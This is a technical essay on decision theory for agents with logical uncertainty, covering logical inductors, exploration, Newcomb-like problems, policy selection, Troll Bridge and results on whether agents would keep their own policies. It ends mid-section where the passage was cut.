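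Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) notes that the dominant theories of rational choice assume an agent can perform every computation relevant to its decision. The rules of probability impose this assumption. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from every statement, including "1 + 1 = 2". A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an agent that is certain of "1 + 1 = 2" must also be certain of the digit.

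The usual defence of these rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Avoiding every such set of bets is too strict a standard for a reasoner with limited time, because a bookmaker can construct one from a single mathematical fact that the reasoner has not worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow the reasoner to lose some bets, but require that no efficient betting strategy can win money from it without limit.

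### A market in mathematical statements

A logical inductor sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical statement and revises its prices each day. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of $0.75 expresses a probability of 75%. Write Pₙ(S) for the price of statement S on day n, which is also called stage n. The prices have to hold up against traders while a theorem prover slowly settles which statements are true:

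- The deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of PA that has a proof of up to n characters.
- A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell at the day's prices. It can consult all the prices so far, but its running time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.
- A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed sum while its possible gains grow without limit. Shares in undecided statements count at their value under every combination of truth values that the published theorems still allow.

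Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem appears on the list, every share is worth $1, and the trader gains another $0.50 each day forever. The trader never risked more than it spent before then, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

*Logical Induction* proves that an algorithm can produce such prices. The algorithm combines the traders into one, keeping each within a budget and adding more traders every day. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

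These prices exist only because the definition requires traders' orders to change continuously with the price. Suppose a statement is true if and only if its own price today is below $0.50. A trader who bought at every price below $0.50 and sold at every other price would profit whatever the price was. If the trader's orders have to change continuously, there is some price at which the trader neither buys nor sells.

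Any pattern that an efficient program can detect ends up in the prices, since a trader could otherwise profit from it. Suppose a program returns 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but nobody can prove this in general. Running the program proves it for a single input, but may take an enormous time. The market still learns to price the claim for the nth input close to $1 by day n, long before the proof appears. Where it finds no pattern, it uses frequencies, so it gives about 10% to the claim that some remote digit of pi is a 7. It also learns to predict its own current prices.

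These guarantees all concern the long run. The market would still be a logical inductor if every price were set to zero on day 23, because one bad day cannot give a trader unlimited profits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), an abridged version of the work, adds that the algorithm does not make decisions, and that it is unclear whether the algorithm has good beliefs about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. An agent needs such beliefs to compare its options, because "I take this action" is false for every action except the one it takes.

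### Choosing by the market's expectations

The market learns from earlier cases, so we use its prices to build a series of agents, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, each facing its own copy of the same problem. Agent n uses the prices of stage n and cares only about its own payoff, Uₙ.

The probability of a statement S given an action is the price of "S and the action" divided by the price of the action. The agent uses these probabilities to calculate the expected payoff of each action, and takes the action with the highest one. This is evidential decision theory with market prices as the probabilities.

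In 2017 Scott Garrabrant described two obstacles to this design. The first is a new form of the spurious counterfactual, and it appears even in the choice between a $5 and a $10 bill. Let the payoff be 0.5 for the five and 1 for the ten. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets, conditional on the agent taking the ten, that the payoff will be 0. The bet pushes the expected payoff of the ten down to about 0, so the agent takes the five. The bet is then called off, and the trader still has all its money for the next round. Some logical inductors therefore lead the agent to take the five every time.

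Commenters replied that provability methods can handle this simple case. The statement "if the agent takes the ten, the payoff is 1" follows directly from the definition of the payoff. If the market prices every proved statement at exactly $1 and keeps its prices consistent with the logic of "and", "or" and "not", no trader can make the ten look worthless, as long as the statement that the agent takes it has a price above zero. Another commenter noted that agents with halting oracles also avoid the mistake, and suspected that it came from approximating such agents with limited computation.

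The reply is correct about the two bills, but it does not extend to the problems where one would want a logical inductor. In those problems, the agent cannot prove in time what its actions lead to, so it has to generalize from experience, and it has no experience of actions it never takes.

Two other proposals run into the same difficulty. One commenter suggested funding extra traders to keep the price of every action above some minimum, so that the wealthy trader would eventually lose its money. But that trader loses only if the agent actually takes the ten, whatever probability the market assigns to this. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen has traders make a separate set of predictions for each action the agent might take, and scores them only on their predictions for the actions that earlier agents took. Predictions about the other actions go untested,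 and Benson-Tilsen thinks the scheme probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals too.

### Exploration

The remaining option is to take every action occasionally. For some small number ε, such as 0.01, an exploring agent with the actions 5 and 10 follows these rules:

1. If Pₙ(Aₙ=5) is below ε, take 5.
2. If Pₙ(Aₙ=10) is below ε, take 10.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff.

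The first two rules resemble the rule that a proof-based agent takes any action it can prove it won't take. If its axioms are sound, the proof-based agent never has to act on that rule, but the exploring agent does have to act on its rule.

If the agent prefers 10, it takes 5 exactly when the price of "Aₙ=5" is below ε. Like the statement about $0.50, this statement is therefore true exactly when its own price is low enough. *Logical Induction* proves that the price of such a statement converges to the threshold, here ε. Traders would profit by buying if the price were clearly below ε, because the agent would take 5, and by selling if it were clearly above, because the agent would take 10. The price therefore settles so close to ε that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on, and so when the agent will take 5. The agent does so about 1% of the time.

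A participant in the discussion of *What would I do* describes a general way to prove how such agents behave, which is to assume that a price does not converge as expected and then find a trader who could profit from the difference.

With the two bills, exploration works. The wealthy trader now loses money whenever the agent takes the ten, so the market learns what the ten is worth, and the agent takes it about 99% of the time. But the agent also keeps making deliberate mistakes. Garrabrant warns that even a small chance of a bad action each time could be disastrous for an agent with many decisions to make.

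### Drescher's problem with one market

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* restates Drescher's problem for logical inductors. The agent uses the prices from stage n, while the predictor has time to compute only those from a much earlier stage, g(n). The predictor might fill the large box if the price of "agent n one-boxes" at stage g(n) is at least $0.95, or it might put in an amount proportional to that price.

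Even an early stage can predict well in the long run. If g(n) = √n, for example, the predictor can use only stage 100 to predict agent 10,000. But "agent n² one-boxes" is easy to write down for each n, so if these statements are all true, the market's day-n price for the nth one approaches $1 as n grows. The predictor therefore eventually predicts correctly an agent that always one-boxes or always two-boxes. If the agent explores 1% of the time, the price settles near $0.99 or $0.01, still far from the cutoff.

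On day n, the history that traders can consult includes the predictor's prices. If g(n) is small enough, the agent can tell exactly what the predictor will do. Otherwise it may remain slightly uncertain, but not enough to change its choice.

Let δ be the agent's probability of being wrong about the forecast. Exploration keeps the probability of each action at about ε or more. Conditioning on an action divides by that action's probability, so it can raise the probability of being wrong to at most about δ/ε. The chance of a full box therefore differs by at most about δ/ε between one-boxing and two-boxing. To favour one-boxing, this difference has to exceed 0.001. If ε is 0.01, δ has to be more than 0.00001, or one in 100,000. An agent more certain of the forecast than that takes both boxes, so the predictor learns to expect two-boxing and leaves the large box empty.

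In the proof-based models, the predictor made up for its lack of computing power with stronger axioms. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* finds that computing power and strength of axioms become a single dimension for logical inductors, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust stronger proof systems. Suppose that the deductive process publishes only theorems of PA, and that ZFC is consistent. Then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the statement that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows.

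Market prices can come to reflect what ZFC proves about programs in the same way. Suppose a trader buys shares in statements about what certain programs return because ZFC has short proofs of them. Each statement can eventually be checked in PA by running the program. If the statements are true, the trader profits until the prices agree with ZFC. In the long run, stronger axioms would therefore give the predictor little that a later stage of the market would not, and the parties differ only in how many stages they can compute.

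This version also answers the objection that the agent two-boxes because it has no reason to trust the predictor. LaVictoire's PA agent could not prove that the forecast about it was correct, but the agent here has seen a long series of forecasts, nearly all right, and confidently expects the next one to be right. It still two-boxes, because it estimates the value of one-boxing from the rare occasions when it one-boxed unexpectedly and the forecast was wrong.

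### How exploration teaches the wrong lesson

Garrabrant's own example shows the learning process most clearly. An agent again chooses between 5 and 10, but its payoff now also depends on what the market expects of it:

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ=5)) / 1000

Taking 10 instead of 5 adds 0.005 to the payoff, while being fully expected to take 5 adds 0.1. An agent that always takes 5, as the market expects, earns (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105, while one that always takes 10 earns (10 + 0)/1000 = 0.010. This is a small version of Newcomb's problem, with taking 5 as one-boxing and the market as the predictor. The predictor is no weaker than the agent, since both use the same prices.

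With an exploration rate of 1%, the payoffs are:

| | Market expects 5 (price $0.99) | Market expects 10 (price $0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes 5 | 0.104 | 0.006 |
| Agent takes 10 | 0.109 | 0.011 |

Suppose that the agent starts out by taking 5 whenever it isn't exploring:

1. The price of "Aₙ=5" settles near $0.99, and the agent usually earns 0.104.
2. In about one round in a hundred, the agent explores and takes 10. The market cannot tell these rounds from the others beforehand, so the price is still $0.99, and the agent earns 0.109.
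3. Traders notice that the payoff is higher when the agent takes 10. The expected payoff given 10 rises to 0.109, against 0.104 given 5.
4. The agent starts taking 10 by choice. The market learns this too, the price of "Aₙ=5" falls to about $0.01, and the agent's usual payoff falls to 0.011.
5. The agent now sometimes explores by taking 5. The market doesn't foresee this either, so the price stays at $0.01, and the agent earns only 0.006. The evidence again favours 10.

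The agent cannot recover the higher payoff. The market learns to predict its own prices, so the agent accurately knows the price x of "Aₙ=5", whatever it is. It therefore compares (5 + 100x)/1000 for choosing 5 with (10 + 100x)/1000 for choosing 10, and the value for 10 is always 0.005 higher.

Both estimates accurately describe what happens when the agent departs from its habit without warning, but not what would happen if it changed the habit. Garrabrant traces the error to the fact that an exploring agent may take an action either because it expects the most from it or because the exploration rule requires it. Other parties may be able to foresee the action only when the agent chooses it deliberately.

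The same process undermines cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agent plays against an opponent of similar power who tries to imitate it, and both begin by cooperating. When the agent explores by betraying the opponent, the opponent doesn't expect it and cooperates. Betrayal therefore looks profitable, and the agent adopts it. The opponent gradually learns to expect this and betrays the agent in return, but the agent regards the opponent's behaviour as independent of its own choice.

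Removing exploration could produce the right action by luck, but it would not be a solution. A wealthy trader could bet that taking 10 pays nothing, with the bet settled only if the agent takes 10. The agent would then always take 5 and earn 0.105, so the bet would never be settled. But the same kind of bet made the agent take the smaller bill.

If the predictor could also foresee the exploratory moves, exploring by taking 5 would pay 0.105 and exploring by taking 10 would pay 0.010, so the agent would correctly learn to take 5. In Drescher's problem, the predictor is too weak to foresee them, which is why exploration fails there, according to *An environment for studying counterfactuals*. An agent could make its exploration foreseeable by basing it on an earlier stage of the market, but *Predictable Exploration* points out that simply running the market for less time also makes the agent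 less intelligent.

### A bit that the predictor does not know

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even if the predictor foresees every exploratory move. Here the predictor has its own logical inductor, Q, which is far more powerful than the agent's. The agent knows the value of a random bit b, either 0 or 1, which the predictor won't learn until much later. The predictor does know exactly what the agent would do for either value of b. The payoff is:

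U = (A + b · 100 · Q(A=5 given b=0)) / 1000

If b is 0, the agent simply gets 0.005 for taking 5 or 0.010 for taking 10. If b is 1, it also gets a bonus of 0.1 if the predictor expects that it would have taken 5 had b been 0. Like the coin toss in Dai's first example, this rewards the agent in one case for what it would have done in the other. Since each value of b is equally likely, the four possible policies have these expected payoffs:

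| Action if b=0 | Action if b=1 | Payoff if b=0 | Payoff if b=1 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.0550 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

The best policy is to take 5 if b is 0 and 10 if b is 1, but an agent that acts on its current beliefs takes 10 in both cases and earns 0.010 each time. If it knows that b is 1, it takes 10 because it can no longer affect what it would have done if b had been 0. If it knows that b is 0, it takes 10 because there is no bonus to win.

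The agent loses most of its expected payoff by knowing b. If it did not know b, it would have to choose the same action for both values of b, and it would expect 0.055 from taking 5 and 0.010 from taking 10. Because the predictor foresees exploration, the market would learn these expected payoffs correctly, and the agent would take 5.

Garrabrant compares the situation to keeping a secret. A person who knows no secret may still refuse to answer a question, even though this hurts them socially, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do know one. Poker players face the same problem when they decide how to play a weak hand.

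Before it learns b, the agent can foresee that it will take 10 either way. If it could rewrite its own program at that point, it would replace its decision theory with one that takes 5 if b turns out to be 0.

### Why there is no prior to return to

An ordinary updateless agent would solve the hidden-bit problem by returning to its prior. It would again assign each value of b a probability of ½ and work out the table, without losing any ability to reason.

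The early prices of a logical inductor cannot serve as such a prior. The market changes its prices as it observes new theorems and as its traders find new patterns. A stage from before the agent learned b therefore also lacks what the market has since learned about arithmetic, the predictor, and how the payoff depends on the agent's policy. There is also no guarantee that the prices at any particular early stage are sensible, as the day 23 example shows.

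The agent also cannot keep its current prices and suppose that b has the other value. Once it knows that b is 1, the price of "b is 0" is close to zero. To calculate a probability given that b is 0, the agent would have to divide one tiny price by another. Traders almost never have to settle bets made on that condition, so a wealthy trader could distort the result at little risk, as with the untaken bill.

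*Logical Induction* proves that if one starts with a logical inductor that has no mathematical axioms and conditions its prices on the axioms of PA, the result is a logical inductor for PA. The inductor without axioms resembles a prior, but its prices also change every day, so it does not provide one fixed set of beliefs to return to. Without the axioms, the agent would also lose its means of working out what programs do, including the predictor. Garrabrant mentions universal inductors, an earlier attempt to build something like a prior for logic, but says they do not work for this purpose.

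The prices converge to a consistent probability distribution that gives every theorem a probability of 1. In Drescher's problem, the forecast is the result of a finite calculation, so the true statement of what it is is one of those theorems. The agent would therefore need to use beliefs from before the market had settled the forecast.

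## Choosing a policy from early beliefs

An agent can use such beliefs if it decides early in its calculation, while it is still unsure of the forecast. The agent Nesov described in 2012 did this only because a programmer had limited its search. Alex Mennen and Abram Demski later proposed agents that decide early by estimating what each choice is worth.

### Mennen's approach

Mennen's agent has a subroutine that estimates probabilities for mathematical statements it has not yet settled. The agent uses these probabilities to calculate the expected payoff given each choice, and decides soon enough for the predictor to simulate the decision. The predictor may have stronger axioms than the agent. The agent cannot prove that those axioms are consistent, but it can consider this likely and so expect a full box if it one-boxes.

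Mennen meant the algorithm to be the simplest one that gets the problem right for good reasons, and did not present it as a general solution. Two variants of the problem show its limits, because in both the agent needs the simulation's result for something other than choosing boxes and so can't just skip it.

In the first variant, the agent has to output the result of the simulation along with its choice. Mennen suggested that the agent could look for ways to split its output into pieces and decide each one separately, so that it could choose boxes early and compute the simulation's result later. The agent would need a rule of thumb for which splits to consider and how much computing power to use on each. It might also have to prove that it will simulate the predictor correctly. Agents have difficulty proving such things about themselves, so Mennen would hand the simulation to a subroutine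 that is easier to analyze. Mennen had no good answer to the second variant, in which the agent needs the result of the simulation as a key.

A more serious worry is that the agent may treat its own choice as evidence about the predictor's axioms. Suppose that a predictor with inconsistent axioms would fill the box whatever the agent does. An agent that trusts itself might reason that it would two-box only if it had made a mistake or if the predictor's axioms were inconsistent, and that a mistake is far less likely. Let e be the probability that it two-boxes by mistake, and i the probability that it two-boxes because the axioms are inconsistent. Its expected payoff given two-boxing is then

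$1,000 + $1,000,000 × i/(i + e).

This exceeds $1,000,000 if i is more than 999 times e. For example, when i is one in a million, the agent two-boxes if it puts its chance of a mistake at one in a billion or less. The predictor's axioms are in fact consistent, so two-boxing is a mistake, and the agent makes it because it trusted itself not to.

Mennen had no proof that the algorithm avoids this, and conceded that the problem was worse than it first seemed. The agent would behave sensibly only if it did not trust itself too much, and that limit would be terrible for an agent that has to rely on its own later decisions. Mennen wanted to replace the conditional expectations with something more like counterfactuals, but had no coherent way to define them.

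### Policy selection

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (December 2017) separates the early decision from the later computation more cleanly. Its agent runs a logical inductor to an early stage f(n) and uses the prices there to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the stage-n prices as input and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor to stage n and follows the policy. Such a program can one-box regardless of the prices and still use their forecast for another purpose, as Mennen's variants require.

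Write P(n) for the prices at stage n, U(n) for the payoff of agent n, and C(n) for the set of policies that the agent considers. E_m is the expected value according to the prices at stage m. The agent is then defined as follows:

```
m = f(n)
best(n) = the policy p in C(n) with the highest
          E_m( U(x), given that f(x) = m and policy(x) = p )
policy(n) = a random member of C(n) if the agent is exploring;
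            otherwise best(n)
A(n) = the action that policy(n) returns when its input is P(n)
```

Demski suggests f(n) = log n as one possibility. With logarithms in base 2, rounded down, agent 1,000,000 chooses its policy at stage 19.

The second definition refers to an unspecified problem x because n may be too large for the early market to price statements that mention it. All that is specified about x is that its early stage is m. Every agent from number 524,288 to number 1,048,575 therefore relies on the same stage-19 estimates. The policy can still depend on the details of problem n, because the stage-n prices cover them. Demski also assumes that even traders with exponential running time cannot exploit the market, which is a stronger condition than usual, so that the early prices are good enough for statements of the required length.

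The set C(n) has to grow, or it might never include the best policy. If it grows too fast, most of its members will have poor estimates, and the policy with the highest estimate will often be one whose estimate is too high. Traders can correct this if the set grows slowly enough. If the chosen policies regularly turn out to be worth δ less than their market estimates, a trader who bets against every policy within some smaller distance ε of the top estimate will make money and push the estimates down. Demski thinks some rate of growth probably allows this, but did not work out the rate.

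### Why the agent one-boxes

Suppose the predictor for agent n uses the prices of stage √n. For agent 1,000,000, this is stage 1,000. The agent chooses its policy at stage 19, before it knows the forecast. The predictor can easily repeat the stage-19 calculation, so it knows the agent's policy before deciding whether to fill the box.

The early market also learns from exploration how much each policy earns. The exploration rule uses statements that the market cannot predict at stage f(n) but can work out at a later stage. The predictor therefore foresees which policy an exploring agent will adopt, and it fills the box for "always one-box" and leaves it empty for "always two-box". As the early stage advances, its estimates approach $1,000,000 for the first policy and $1,000 for the second, so the agent one-boxes. At stage 1,000,000 the agent knows that the box is full, but its policy does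 not use that knowledge.

If f(n) comes after the predictor's stage, the early market's prices already reflect the forecast. The expected contents of the box are then the same whichever policy the agent adopts, so the agent two-boxes as before.

The exact policy depends on how the predictor uses its confidence to decide how much money to put in the box. Suppose the agent randomizes using statements that the predictor cannot settle, and let q be the probability that the agent one-boxes. Suppose also that the predictor's confidence in one-boxing is q.

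One predictor fills the box if it is at least 95% confident that the agent will one-box. If q, the probability that the agent one-boxes, is above 0.95, the agent always gets the million, plus $1,000 whenever it two-boxes, for an expected payoff of $1,000,000 + $1,000 × (1 − q). The best policy is to one-box just over 95% of the time, which pays about $1,000,050. If q is below 0.95, the box is empty and the agent's expected payoff is $1,000 × (1 − q).

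Another predictor puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, $1,000,000 × q. The agent then expects $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q), which equals $1,000 + $999,000 × q. Each percentage point added to q raises the expected payoff by $9,990, so the best policy is to one-box every time.

| Probability of one-boxing | Payoff with a 95% cutoff | Payoff with proportional filling |
|---|---|---|
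| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.50 | $500 | $500,500 |
| 0.94 | $60 | $940,060 |
| 0.96 | $1,000,040 | $960,040 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The extra $50 from the cutoff is hardly worth pursuing in practice. If there is more than a 1 in 20,000 chance that the predictor's confidence falls below 95%, the agent does better by always one-boxing.

### Other problems it solves

The same method handles Garrabrant's problem with the hidden bit. If the early market's prices do not yet reflect b, the agent can use them to compare all four policies. Once the prices accurately estimate what each policy pays, the agent will choose the best one, which is to take 5 if b is 0 and 10 if b is 1. It applies this policy when it later learns b. It does not have to recover a prior, because it chose the policy before learning b.

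Dai's example of a coin-toss bet comes from Nesov, who called it counterfactual mugging. If a digit of pi replaces the coin, a policy-selection agent agrees to pay when the digit is too hard to compute by stage f(n). In another of Demski's examples, a creator builds an agent to plant flowers but runs it only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant them, but planting is no worse for it than never existing. It will choose to plant if the early market is still unsure whether the creator will run it. If the inductor's axioms or first observations already imply that the agent exists, no choice of f gives a stage early enough for the market to be unsure.

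*Predictable Exploration*, an earlier sketch of the method, explains why the agent should explore policies and not just actions. If the agent predictably cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the other player has a reason to betray it, so exploring cooperation as an action would teach the agent to betray. The agent could instead explore the policy of cooperating slightly more often than it expects the other player to, which gives the other player a reason to cooperate. This may still fail against a shrewd opponent, who can betray the agent until it adopts a more generous policy.

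A commenter on the same post argues that proof-based agents cannot make a similar move. Suppose that the agent reasons in PA, and that the predictor has less time but also has an axiom that PA is consistent. The agent would need to prove that the predictor will foresee its choice if it one-boxes now, and that it will get at most $1,000 if it thinks for longer. It has to prove the first claim early, while its run is still short enough for the predictor to analyze. Proving the second takes a long time, because the agent has to check that the predictor's search reaches no false conclusions, since a false conclusion might let the agent get the money from both boxes. The commenter thinks it very unlikely that any one length of search allows both proofs, because of the limited-length version of Löb's theorem. An early market can probably reach both conclusions, since it can learn to trust a predictor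 with stronger axioms without a proof.

### How early to choose

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because its success depends on f, and the method provides no guidance on choosing f. The early beliefs must be sensible but not yet include the damaging knowledge. The results describe only what happens as n grows, and they take far longer to appear when f grows slowly. If f(n) is log n, the first agent to choose its policy at stage 1,000 is number 2^1,000, which has 302 digits.

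A single bad stage can also affect many agents. The definition of a logical inductor allows every price to be zero on day 23. If that happened, then with the same f, all 8,388,608 agents whose early stage is 23 would choose their policies using those uninformative prices.

No single f is right for every predictor either. If f keeps growing, some other predictor uses a stage that grows even more slowly, and the agent will know that predictor's forecast when it chooses its policy. It will also know a digit of pi that is easy to compute. A slower f would cover these cases but require the agent to accept stranger early beliefs, which Demski regards as a real trade-off.

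One argument for choosing early is that the agent can still decide to wait. A policy can be any program, so the stage-19 market could pick one that runs the inductor to stage 500 and chooses a policy there. An agent that waits until stage 500 cannot go back and decide at stage 19. But this helps only if the early market can tell when to wait, which requires some of the good judgment it lacks. Stuart Armstrong had suggested looking for problems like Drescher's at the very start and deciding immediately how to act in them. Demski gave a similar objection, that the initial beliefs are too poor to recognize such problems.

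Richard Ngo suggested applying the method to itself. The agent would run the inductor to stage f(f(n)) and use those beliefs to decide how its stage-f(n) beliefs should choose the policy. With f(n) = log n, agent 1,000,000 would make its first decision using its stage-4 beliefs. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on logically updateless agents, replied that extra levels help in some cases but don't change the trade-off. They protect the agent more from damaging knowledge, but they also make its policy depend more on very early and foolish beliefs.

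Soto argued that no general solution exists, because an agent can know which facts to ignore only if it has already thought about them, and so learned them, or if it started with the right beliefs by luck. Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better to find a method that respects human intuitions about what to ignore. An agent may give up control to beings that people don't think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

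Soto argues convincingly against a universal f, but an agent may not need one if it can ignore some facts and use others that it learned at the same time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates this with a variant of Nesov's coin-toss bet in which the predictor asks for $10 on heads and offers $100 on tails. The coin is biased, every degree of bias is equally likely, and the agent first sees some practice flips.

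Suppose that the agent sees ten heads in a row. The probability of heads on the next flip is then 11/12. Whether the agent should still agree to pay depends on how the predictor judges it:

- If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the flips it actually saw, the agent should use them. Paying is worthwhile only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. At 11/12, it loses about $0.83 on average, so the agent should refuse.
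- If the predictor instead pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all the practice flips it might have seen, the agent should pay whatever it saw. Judged beforehand, a rule of paying after ten heads costs about $0.83 and brings in about $4.55, because it also raises the chance of a reward after other practice flips.

The agent should therefore use a piece of information if its response affects neither the probability of getting that information nor the payoff it would have received after getting different information. In Drescher's problem, a digit of pi passes this test, but the forecast does not, because a policy of one-boxing makes a forecast of one-boxing more likely. The test gives the right answer when the agent applies it using beliefs that leave the forecast uncertain. The earlier test of this kind gave the wrong answer because the agent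 applied it after computing the forecast, when no choice could change the forecast's probability.

Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to apply the test to computations in general. They treat an agent's complete set of prices as the observation, because thinking for longer does not give the agent a neat list of new facts. But a statement listing all the current prices is much longer than any the market has priced. Unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat extends the market's beliefs to such long statements, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would make those beliefs usable. *Predictable Exploration* suggests a simpler approach in which policies respond to only a few key beliefs, but doesn't say how to pick them.

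### Troll Bridge

One problem defeats policy selection for every f that keeps growing. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying pays 5 and crossing pays 10, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, and the agent then gets 0:

```
U(n):
    if A(n) = "stay", return 5
    if agent n is exploring, return 0
    otherwise, return 10
```

The agent should cross whenever it is not exploring. But if its early beliefs are pessimistic, it will cross only when exploring. The bridge then blows up every time the agent crosses, which seems to confirm those beliefs. In the choice between the two bills, exploration instead corrected a mistaken belief.

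Optimistic early beliefs don't save the agent, because it will eventually find a proof that crossing is bad. Let T be the statement "if agent n crosses, it gets 0". Demski sketches the proof as follows:

1. Suppose that the inductor's list of theorems includes T by stage f(n).
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Either it is exploring, or best(n) is a policy that crosses.
3. If n is large enough, the early market takes proven theorems into account properly. It then expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so best(n) does not cross.
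4. The agent must therefore be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.
5. Lines 2 to 4 show that if the agent crosses, it gets 0, which is what T states. So if T is provable by stage f(n), T is true.
6. The axioms can prove line 5. By Löb's theorem, they therefore prove T.
7. Once the early market has seen this proof, best(n) is to stay, and the agent crosses only when it explores.

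The conclusion is a spurious counterfactual. T is true of this agent only because it refuses to cross except when exploring. If best(n) crossed, the agent would get 10.

A slower-growing f only postpones the failure. Suppose the proof takes effect at stage 1,000. With f(n) = log n, agents numbered below 2^1,000 may still cross, but all later agents refuse. An f that stopped growing could prevent the proof from ever taking effect, but every later agent would then choose its policy using the same primitive beliefs. In Drescher's problem, by contrast, the predictor's stage also grows with n, so a suitable f can stay below it.

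Demski had not checked the sketch in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano wanted more care with the phrase "large enough" and with the use of Löb's theorem, and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money was determined to make the agent cross. Demski answered that if prices jump to $1 as soon as a theorem is proved, that trader is ruined immediately, which supports line 3. If prices instead rise to $1 quickly but not instantly, the delay might block the argument, though Demski would be surprised if it did.

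The agent can get 10 just by crossing when it is not exploring, since the troll would then leave the bridge alone. This counts against another possible objection, that the problem is unfair because the troll responds to the agent's reason for crossing, so the same action can yield either 10 or 0.

### Whether the agent would keep its policy

By stage n, a policy-selection agent in Drescher's problem knows that the large box is full. According to its beliefs at that point, it would gain $1,000 by dropping its policy. It keeps the policy because its program uses those beliefs only as the policy directs. This arrangement could fail if the agent were able to rewrite its program and wanted to. Benson-Tilsen describes a conflict between an agent's earlier and later selves, which suggests that it might want to.

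Demski imagines an agent that chooses one policy for a whole series of decisions, and ignores cases where the agent would rewrite its program to make it faster or to win a prize for rewriting it. If a policy would otherwise replace itself with another that runs equally fast, it could instead look up the market's prediction of what the other policy would do, and do the same. Demski therefore thinks some kind of consistency over time can probably be proved, but did not prove it. Even with such a proof, the early market would have fixed the policy permanently. The agent could not keep thinking about which policy to follow, and it could borrow ideas from better policies only if its first policy was clever enough to look for them.

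*Understanding Trust* proves results about agents that start from an ordinary prior. An agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self when given the chance. The simplest result concerns an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. This result assumes that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected payoff, even if only one involves self-modification. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. The two have the same expected payoff, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

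This assumption fails in Drescher's problem, where programs that take the same action can receive different payoffs. Suppose an agent would one-box only after a long calculation that the predictor can't analyze. It could gain $1,000,000 by rewriting itself as a program that one-boxes at once, if it did so early enough for the predictor to foresee the change. The theorem therefore does not show that an agent would keep its program in this problem, which policy selection was meant to solve. It would apply if the predictor could recognize every policy equally well, however the agent carried it out.

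Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for another reason. An agent that chooses everything in one calculation does not have to trust its later self, since it already knows what that self will do. They therefore also consider Dai's original version of updateless decision theory, which chooses its response to each observation separately. This agent knows that its later choices will follow the same rule, but not what those choices will be. They prove that it never strictly prefers to modify itself either, on five assumptions:

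- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force further modifications.
- Modifying a response has the same expected payoff as only appearing to modify it, given that the agent would have responded in the new way anyway.
- The response that looks best on its own is also part of the best combination of responses.
- The agent knows which decision rule it follows.
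- The agent expects at least as much from "whatever response my calculation finds best" as from the best response itself.

The last assumption is very demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, which an agent with limited computing power usually can't do.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes that assumption. It first shows that if the agent underestimates the best combination by at most ε, it can prefer a self-modification by at most ε. The paper then considers an agent that learns over repeated rounds, and shows that the agent's average error shrinks to zero, so its average preference for modifying itself does too. The agent may still want to modify itself in some rounds.

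The follow-up needs other conditions instead. In one version, the probabilities of the agent's responses to different observations must be independent of each other. A second version drops this condition, but the agent may then settle for a policy that is not the best overall. In a third, the agent commits to trying every combination of responses infinitely often, though in a shrinking share of rounds. This removes the need for special assumptions about how the payoffs of different combinations compare, but it does not help an agent that acts only once.

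These proofs also assume that each combination of responses has a fixed average payoff that the agent can learn. In Drescher's problem, the average payoff of one-boxing depends on how often the predictor expects it, so it changes with the agent's habits. The learning result would apply more naturally if the agent chose among whole policies that the predictor could recognize, since "always one-box" would then have a stable value of $1,000,000.

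## Testing strategies and learning over repeated rounds

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) is a method for choosing among whole strategies when an agent faces the same kind of problem repeatedly. Its inventors developed it in late 2016, after the exploring agents that use a logical inductor, but set it aside because they thought an ADT agent would crash into a copy of itself in a game of chicken. Diffractor revived ADT in the 2018 write-up that also proposed regret-free problems.

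An exploring agent estimates an action's value from the results it got when it took that action. An ADT agent uses its models of the problem to calculate what a program such as "always one-box" would earn in its place, so it doesn't have to try the program out.

### How the agent chooses

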